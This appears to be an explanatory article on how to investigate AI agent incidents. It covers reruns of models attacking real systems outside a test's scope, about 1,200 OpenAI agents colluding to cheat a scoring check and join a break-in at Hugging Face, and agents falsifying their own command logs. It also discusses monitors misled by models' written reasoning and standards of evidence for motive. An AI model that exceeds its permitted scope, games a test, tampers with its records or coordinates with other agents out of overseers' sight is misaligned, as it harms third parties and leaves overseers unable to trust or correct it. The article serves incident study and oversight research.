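| Information added | Runs in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real system |
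|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record for an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of them only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, as expected of an agent that already knew this, but information about permission made a large difference. The experiment therefore supports what the model had written. Its answers to questions are also consistent with this, since it said the company was real in 89% of replies and said it was authorised to access the system in 75%.

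Opus 4.7 may still have acted recklessly. It mistakenly believed it had permission, but when Anthropic asked it what the system was, it gave on average a 25% probability that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. It kept attacking without checking, and in reruns its reasoning questioned ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time.

### A replication, and a later incident

To find out how common such behaviour was, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The software running the exercise tried to provoke misbehaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

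In every harmful run, the model had written, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. The replication is therefore good evidence that Mythos 5 acts more harmfully than the newer models in this kind of setting, but it can't show what any of them would do to a target they believed was real.

In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports findings that the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic published on October 23. During a test in July, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. In reruns from one point in the transcript, it started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. According to the institute, the model persisted even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

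This conflicts with the September reruns, in which a plain statement that the target was real stopped the original plan. The wording and situations differed, so both results may be correct. But the later result makes it harder to argue that Mythos 5 does the right thing once it has the facts, and strengthens the diagnosis of recklessness.

Anthropic found no single root cause, but training may explain part of the pattern. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that a website or application was simulated, which was true in those episodes. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may come to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. It also left out of Mythos 5's training some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and now considers the omission a mistake.

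### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident that had prompted Anthropic's search. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, which left many agents with an impossible task.

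The agents should have been isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Over several days they worked together on ways to cheat the test, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

The agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they thought a scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting their answers. Their false belief helps explain why they wanted to know more about the scorer, but not why they were willing to break into another company to find out.

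### Gaps and altered entries in the transcripts

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it used a simple search for agents that had used the message board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The combined set had about 1,300 transcripts, all with the raw chain of thought.

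To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators had an AI analyst trace 100 random messages back to their authors. It found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases and a likely author in six more. The investigators concluded that the transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the messages and contained a little over 90% of the messages themselves. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because its machine had been reset.

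The fuller set also showed that some agents had tampered with their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, the record of what a command did or returned is false. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests. They can't rule out subtler changes, since a successful one would be hard to detect, but they would have expected to see some intermediate attempts if agents had managed such changes.

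The agents had falsified some of the commands and output in the log, which investigators normally treat as its most reliable part. A search for agents manipulating their written reasoning to fool the scorer found none. The authors don't know why the agents left their reasoning alone, since a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. One suggestion is that the agents may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on it.

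### Inferring motive without rerunning the model

An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators could not query it, so they had to infer motives from what the agents wrote and did.

They had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label each agent's apparent reasons for joining, allowing several per agent.

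| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Agents received 3.7 labels on average, so the table is better evidence of what they mentioned than of why they acted. A reason that nearly every agent mentioned may not have been decisive, as with investor protection in the fundraising experiment, and the 97 agents that showed interest in the scorer might have joined without that interest.

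The analysts also assigned each agent a main motive. For about 60% of agents, it was understanding the scorer, and for about 30%, it was finding solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues say these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the labels carefully.

The agents' behaviour gives the scorer explanation some independent support. They could already produce answers, and many were confident that their tasks were impossible, so stolen solutions would have helped them little. One of the main coordinators also hoped that Hugging Face's systems would lead to the programs the agents were supposed to attack. It seemed to lose interest when others found no such connection, as one would expect if that had been its reason for taking part. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

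Other behaviour suggests that the agents influenced one another. The share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them found a way in, and many had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of success but could produce information for the rest. Sacrificing its own task is better evidence that an agent wants to help than writing about helping, although several of these agents thought they had already spoiled their chances and had little to lose. They may also have been following a habit, since an OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in some cases.

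There is firmer evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their task. Many wrote that the attack was out of scope, and the investigators found no agent that concluded otherwise. One acknowledged this and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. Each search covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, but the results show that ignorance of the limits can't explain the whole attack.

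With access to the model, the investigators could have tested the main motive by telling agents that nobody would read their transcripts and counting how many still joined. A large drop in that number would have supported the scorer explanation. If nearly all had still joined, the invitation from other agents or a habit of exploring any system within reach would have been a better explanation.

### How reliable the AI analysts were

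Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and no team could have read them all in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied on agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

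The results also depended on how strictly an analyst applied a category. A narrow search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser searches found about 50%. A search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were genuine.

Bias is a more serious problem for judging motive. The investigators found that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The analyst that reported this didn't make the deception clear. A second analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have made it sound too concerning, partly because other agents had approved the change.

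GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that their analysts were lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They could have partly checked the analysis by using another developer's model for some of it, or by reading a sample by hand. If they had checked the labels of 30 of the 100 agents and found no errors, the overall error rate would probably have been below 10%.

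Anthropic also relied heavily on AI graders, and it trusts comparisons between conditions more than single rates. If the true attack rate is 45% in both versions of an experiment, a grader that misses a fifth of all attacks will report 36% for both, and the comparison will still correctly show no difference. The comparison becomes unreliable if the edit made between versions also affects the grader, for instance by making the agent write a more persuasive excuse.

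A rate also depends on what the grader counts. At the same point in Mythos 5's transcript, one experiment found that about 45% of reruns acted outside the test environment, while another found that about 77% went ahead on the next turn.

### Terms of access

An obvious objection to the OpenAI investigation is that the company controlled too much of it. OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the report. It commented on emphasis and tone as well as facts. It also allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100, so the report paraphrases others. A paraphrase can make a guess look like a firm belief, which matters when inferring motive.

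The agreed questions also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. They fell short of METR's own standard. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

Wijk and colleagues answer much of this in the report. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI twice invited the team back and gave it broader data when it pointed out gaps. The team also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its substantive claims.

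They deserve credit for the admission, but readers can't tell which decisions it affected. The redactions probably hindered the search for a motive less than the lack of access to the main model and the exclusion of its training.

Anthropic had the opposite problem. It had access to its models, training data and staff, but it was judging itself. It published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis, and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. In July, Anthropic had said the two were also discussing letting METR run the models, which would allow it to repeat the reruns.

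### Where the evidence agreed and where it clashed

The evidence was most consistent for Opus 4.7, whose written reasoning, later answers and reruns all suggested that it believed it had permission. For Mythos 5, the written reasoning supported an innocent explanation, but most of the other evidence counted against it.

Anthropic measured how misleading that reasoning could be by giving the transcripts to an automated monitor. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% without it. The research model's reasoning had the opposite effect. The monitor flagged nothing when given only the actions and their results, and would have caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm. An investigator should therefore have one reader judge the actions alone and another judge the full transcript, then look closely at where they disagree.

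Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than reruns or internal evidence, because researchers have the most experience interpreting the first two. This is surprising, since the July diagnosis came from relying on written reasoning. The reruns did the most to change that diagnosis, by showing that the research model's decision to stop was rare and that Mythos 5's stated doubts had little effect on what it did. The internal evidence alone was too weak to change it.

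In the Hugging Face investigation, additional transcripts filled in the sequence of events and revealed the altered entries, but the explanation of the agents' motives still rests mainly on what they wrote. This explanation has more support than Anthropic's July diagnosis did, because the agents' actions broadly fit it and many of the agents admitted to exceeding their task. However, nobody has yet tried the kind of test that the July diagnosis failed.

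## How strong the evidence must be, and what records it needs

Anthropic's July report used the models' written reasoning to support a claim about what they believed, though it is better evidence of what they wrote. Claims about a destructive run need very different amounts of evidence, so investigators should decide which claim they are making before they collect any. Kirgis and colleagues say much the same about searching logs. They say that anyone making a causal claim has to worry about false alarms as well as missed cases, and they advise against such claims without an experiment or something close to one.

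### Five claims about a deletion

The table lists five claims about the agent that deleted "orders_old", from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent issued this command | The command in the transcript, matched by time and login to a record the agent couldn't edit, such as the database's audit log |
| It had this information | The exact prefix of the call that produced the command, with the information in it |
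| It tends to act this way here | Repeated runs from that prefix, reported with the number of runs, the number of deletions and a margin of error |
| This consideration drives the tendency | A change to that consideration alone that moves the deletion rate by more than chance, and an irrelevant change of similar size that doesn't |
| It meant to cause the harm | Evidence that the agent expected the harm, a fall in deletions when they no longer cause it, and tests that rule out innocent explanations |

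The audit log matters because a transcript can be wrong, as some of those from the Hugging Face attack were.

The presence of information in an agent's context doesn't show that the agent used it. If the user's "do not delete" is 200,000 tokens back in the prefix, the investigator can report that the instruction was there, but not that it affected what the agent did.

Removing a factor can make an action less common even if that factor was not the motive. Singh and colleagues, in *Why did my model do that*, separate motivating factors, which give a model a reason to act, from enabling factors, which lead it to act on a reason it already has. Their example of an enabling factor is a sentence telling Kimi K2.5 that people rarely checked its workflow. Without that sentence, the model warned investors less often, but when the documents contained nothing worrying, it gave no warnings whether or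 not the sentence was there. An instruction to finish a job without asking questions could similarly make a deletion more likely without being the reason for it.

An agent that deletes a database it knows is off limits, just to finish its task, is misaligned in the sense used in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, even if it doesn't want to cause damage. Investigators should make clear whether they mean "misaligned" or "hostile", because "misaligned" is the weaker accusation.

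Investigators can run the tests in the last row only if the deletion recurs. If it never does, the agent may still have intended the damage, but it is safer to report only that the agent wrote a plan to destroy the orders and carried it out, even if the plan names the damage as the goal.

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) sort evidence about models into three kinds. Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate under stated conditions. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has some harmful effect, whatever the intent. Causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and requires interventions and tests of other explanations. Without causal evidence, they would treat any statement about intent as unsupported and have researchers make a weaker claim instead.

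One example of good causal evidence is a 2024 study which found that a direction in the activations of several open models controlled refusals. When the researchers removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, but their scores on general tests barely changed. The test scores matter because damaging a model can also change its behaviour.

### The case against anecdotes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming (the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, which became famous as evidence of real language. But nobody had worked out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that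 the trainers had been prompting him without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange.

An agent's confession to deleting a database is striking and people repeat it, but they seldom check how readily the same agent would confess to a deletion it didn't carry out.

Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to report rates, use control conditions, define the behaviour they are testing and be careful with words such as "pretending". Many studies give a model two conflicting goals and interpret wavering between them as sinister. As a control, Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless story, in which the model has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If it wavers there too, the wavering is poor evidence that it wants to survive or gain power. Similarly, if an agent deleted something despite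 an instruction to ask first, an investigator could test whether it also ignores that instruction when renaming a draft.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that anecdotes are not enough, even when the worst case is very bad. They give the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's good serve out. One bad call could be a mistake, so we need to know whether the player does it repeatedly. We also need to know whom the bad calls favour, because a short-sighted player makes them repeatedly too, whereas a cheat's would mostly favour the cheat. Similarly, repeated deletions show that an agent is unreliable, but to learn what the deletions are for, an investigator has to check whether they become rarer when they don't help the agent.

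The critique by Summerfield and colleagues applies best to general claims about what models are like. The owner of a lost database is asking about one event and can't wait for a large sample of similar ones. They also worry that safety researchers, who are often already concerned about rogue AI, will read too much into what they see. That is reasonable, but a company investigating its own product may be biased the other way, and in its July report Anthropic described its models more favorably than the evidence allowed. Summerfield and colleagues do accept that early, less rigorous reports are sometimes justified because models improve so quickly.

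### Agreement between methods

*Model Incrimination* uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence, because nobody has access to the true reason for a model's action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* adds that the experiments shouldn't share possible sources of error.

The best argument for this approach is its record of ten cases, listed in the post, in which researchers found benign explanations for alarming behaviour. In one, Anthropic inserted fake defamatory content about itself into a test, and Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated web search results. This looked like deception, but closer study suggested that the model had taken the content for a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore.

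That case also shows a weakness of experiments, which can only converge on explanations that somebody has thought to test. Few investigators would have thought of this one.

The experiments are also hard to make independent. Reruns, resampling and prompt edits may all start from the same reconstructed prefix, and the same AI model may grade all the results. An error in the prefix or the grading could make the experiments agree on a wrong answer. When Gupta and colleagues rescored identical responses using different graders and scoring rules, the share classed as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also audited a deception benchmark with a reported 97.1% agreement with human raters, and found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the correct facts needed to judge whether a model was being deceptive.

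These investigations have so far mostly ended in innocent explanations. Those explanations may be correct, or the methods may be better at clearing a model than at showing that it acted on purpose. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes testing the methods on two models created to take the same bad action, one by mistake and one on purpose. Investigators would then write a report that should convince an outside judge that only the second model acted on purpose.

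The researchers tried a rough version of this in which an agent had to repay a friend by sending money to the friend's email address. One model had a hidden task of sending the money to an address that differed by one letter. The other did the job normally, and the researchers then edited its context so that the wrong letter appeared throughout. Testing the method on many such pairs would make it possible to estimate its error rate, which agreement between experiments can't provide.

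### Reporting only patterns

A more sceptical position is that investigators should report only which situations make a behaviour more or less common, without attributing motives. Many motives fit the same action, and there may be no single motive to find. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports Lindsey's suggestion that a model could be "split-brained", with one part of its computation driving an action while another represents disapproval of it. Kimi K2 Thinking's contradictory answers about its own cheating fit this view.

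The post responds by defining a motive as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many contexts. A motive defined this way is a pattern of behaviour, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The claim that an agent deletes databases to free space predicts how often it will delete them in different situations, so reporting those rates already conveys most of the claim's content. The word "motive" adds a prediction about untested situations, so investigators should use it only after several such predictions have proved correct.

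Avoiding the word altogether would make it harder to choose a remedy. The post gives the example of a filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them. The filter should be enough for a confused agent, but an agent deliberately subverting its developer would look for a way around it. A developer who had only a list of the situations in which past deletions occurred might not know which kind of agent to prepare for.

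Gupta and colleagues take a middle position on vocabulary. They would keep words such as "deception" as long as researchers define them in each study by something measurable. For example, researchers could define deception as making false statements that increase reward while having access to the correct information.

### How little silence settles

Suppose the agent's complete reasoning contains nothing about why it deleted "orders_old". Before reading it, the investigator thought there was a 90% chance of an honest mistake, a 9.9% chance of recklessness and a 0.1% chance of a hostile aim. The investigator also estimates how often each kind of agent would leave out its reasons. These figures are invented.

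Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of silence under that explanation, then divides by the total, which here is 0.5301.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of silence | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | 90% | 50% | 0.4500 | 84.9% |
| Recklessness | 9.9% | 80% | 0.0792 | 14.9% |
| Hostile aim | 0.1% | 90% | 0.0009 | 0.2% |

Silence makes recklessness about 1.5 times as likely, but an honest mistake is still by far the most likely explanation. The probability of a hostile aim rises from 0.1% to 0.17%. Even if hostile agents were always silent, the probability would reach only 0.19%, because honest agents are silent so often.

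Raising the probability of a hostile aim from 0.1% to 50% would take evidence about 1,000 times more likely if the agent had that aim than if it didn't. Three independent findings, each ten times more likely, would be enough, and five would raise the probability to 99%. But if three findings all came from one mistake by the same grader, they would count as at most one finding, and the probability would be no more than about 1%. Researchers who rely on agreement between methods emphasize independence for this reason.

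A company can have good reason to guard against an explanation it thinks is very unlikely. Suppose a hostile agent would eventually cause $50 million of damage, and removing the agent's access to backups would prevent this for $20,000. The precaution is worthwhile if the probability that the agent is hostile is above 0.04% (20,000 / 50,000,000).

The precaution is clearly worthwhile at 0.17%, but it was already worthwhile at 0.1%, so the silence did not change the decision. The starting estimate matters much more. If the investigator had started at 0.01%, the probability after reading the reasoning would be about 0.017%, too low to justify the precaution on these grounds. The company might still want it as protection against careless agents.

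Gupta and colleagues discuss the objection that strict standards of evidence can be dangerous, since people used calls for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels. They agree that preliminary evidence can justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and object only to describing uncertain findings as settled. Summerfield and colleagues also argue that high stakes shouldn't change how researchers assess the evidence. In the example, the stakes should be counted in the $50 million and shouldn't affect the 0.17%.

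### What to record

Investigators can establish a claim only if someone kept the records it depends on. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says a rerun requires at least the full message history and snapshots of the file system. If the agent used outside services that can't be restored, the paper suggests having a language model simulate their replies.

Ezell and colleagues separate what every incident report should include from what companies should keep for investigators who ask.

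| Subject | In the incident report | Kept and available on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted extracts that bear on the incident | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and each part of the scaffold, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| System | Exact version, and settings such as temperature and random seed where these aren't sensitive | Records of training and of changes between versions; in severe cases, scaffold code and access to the model |
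| Tools | Name, version, what the tool lets the agent do and what login it needs | Each request and reply, errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

Ezell and colleagues borrow from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from the organisation down to an individual's error. For agents, the chain starts with system factors such as training, continues with contextual factors such as unclear instructions, and ends with errors in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. They call these last errors cognitive, but say the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. In the "orders_old" case, the misleading name could be the contextual factor, and mistaking the database for a stale copy could be the error of understanding. The company could then rename the database without waiting for a better model.

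METR wants independent investigators to have more access than this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes requests METR made in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. METR asked that investigators be able to interview staff, run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.

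Access to training data would help investigators work out how the agent came to have the motive, which they couldn't learn from even a perfect record of one run. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

Transcripts can contain customer records, private messages and passwords, so companies have good reason not to keep them forever. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping them for a limited period by default and extending it if an incident needs further investigation. They suggest longer periods where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when agents make financial decisions. They would also restrict which customers can opt out of storage altogether. If nobody notices a deletion for months, the transcript may be gone by the time anyone investigates,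 so companies might keep records of destructive commands longer than other records.

Redacting a transcript protects privacy, but an investigator who reruns the redacted version may be testing a different situation. When Anthropic replaced a real company's name with a fictitious one, its research model never backed off from the attack. It is better to redact the published version and let investigators use the original under supervision.

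Text takes up so little space that storage costs are rarely a good reason to discard it. A run of a million tokens takes up roughly 4 megabytes. Storing the activations for the same run would take about 960 gigabytes for a hypothetical model with 60 layers and 8,000 activations per layer per token, at two bytes each. It makes more sense to keep the text and the exact model, and recompute the activations if someone needs them.

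Staff time is probably a bigger expense. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that investigations take so much labour that many false alarms would make them unworkable. Kirgis and colleagues argue that, when testing agents, reading a small set of logs closely is more informative than paying for more runs. Close reading is also a sensible way to start investigating a deletion, but a claim about what caused it will still need reruns.

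Companies also want to protect their prompts, scaffold code and training methods. Kirgis and colleagues recommend anonymising logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work on the company's premises or through special interfaces. Such arrangements can still leave a lot out of an investigation. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover the earlier incidents from training or OpenAI's own investigation process, according to beSpacific (2026), which republished part of the investigators' report. Trade secrecy is a fair reason to limit who sees a record, but it doesn't justify deleting the record or announcing an agent's motive while withholding the evidence for it.

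### What the law requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or to operate critical infrastructure, to log events automatically. Companies that supply or use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and suppliers must report serious incidents. Ordinary coding agents usually fall outside this category, so these duties probably wouldn't have applied to the losses at PocketOS or DataTalks.Club. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so the date may have changed.

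The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues describe a draft code of practice under which developers would commit to reporting the chain of events and analysing the root cause. When they wrote in 2025, the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what information to use. The Act doesn't mention chains of thought, random seeds or the prefix at each step. A company could therefore follow the Act's logging rules and still lack the records needed to explain why an agent acted.

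A proposed US federal rule of evidence, Rule 707, could affect how courts treat claims about an agent's motive. The federal judiciary published it for public comment in August 2025. It would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the standard that Rule 702 sets for expert testimony, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Under the usual timetable for federal rules, it could not take effect before December 2027.

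As published, the proposal would probably not cover a plain list of commands and times, because such a list contains no conclusions. It could cover an AI analyst's finding that an agent acted recklessly. An agent's confession is harder to classify. If a company offered it to prove what caused a deletion, a court might treat it as a machine's opinion on a technical question, and the company would struggle to show that the agent had used a reliable method. Rule 702 would already cover an engineer's testimony about reruns, and the engineer would have to defend the number of runs, the controls and the accuracy of the grading.
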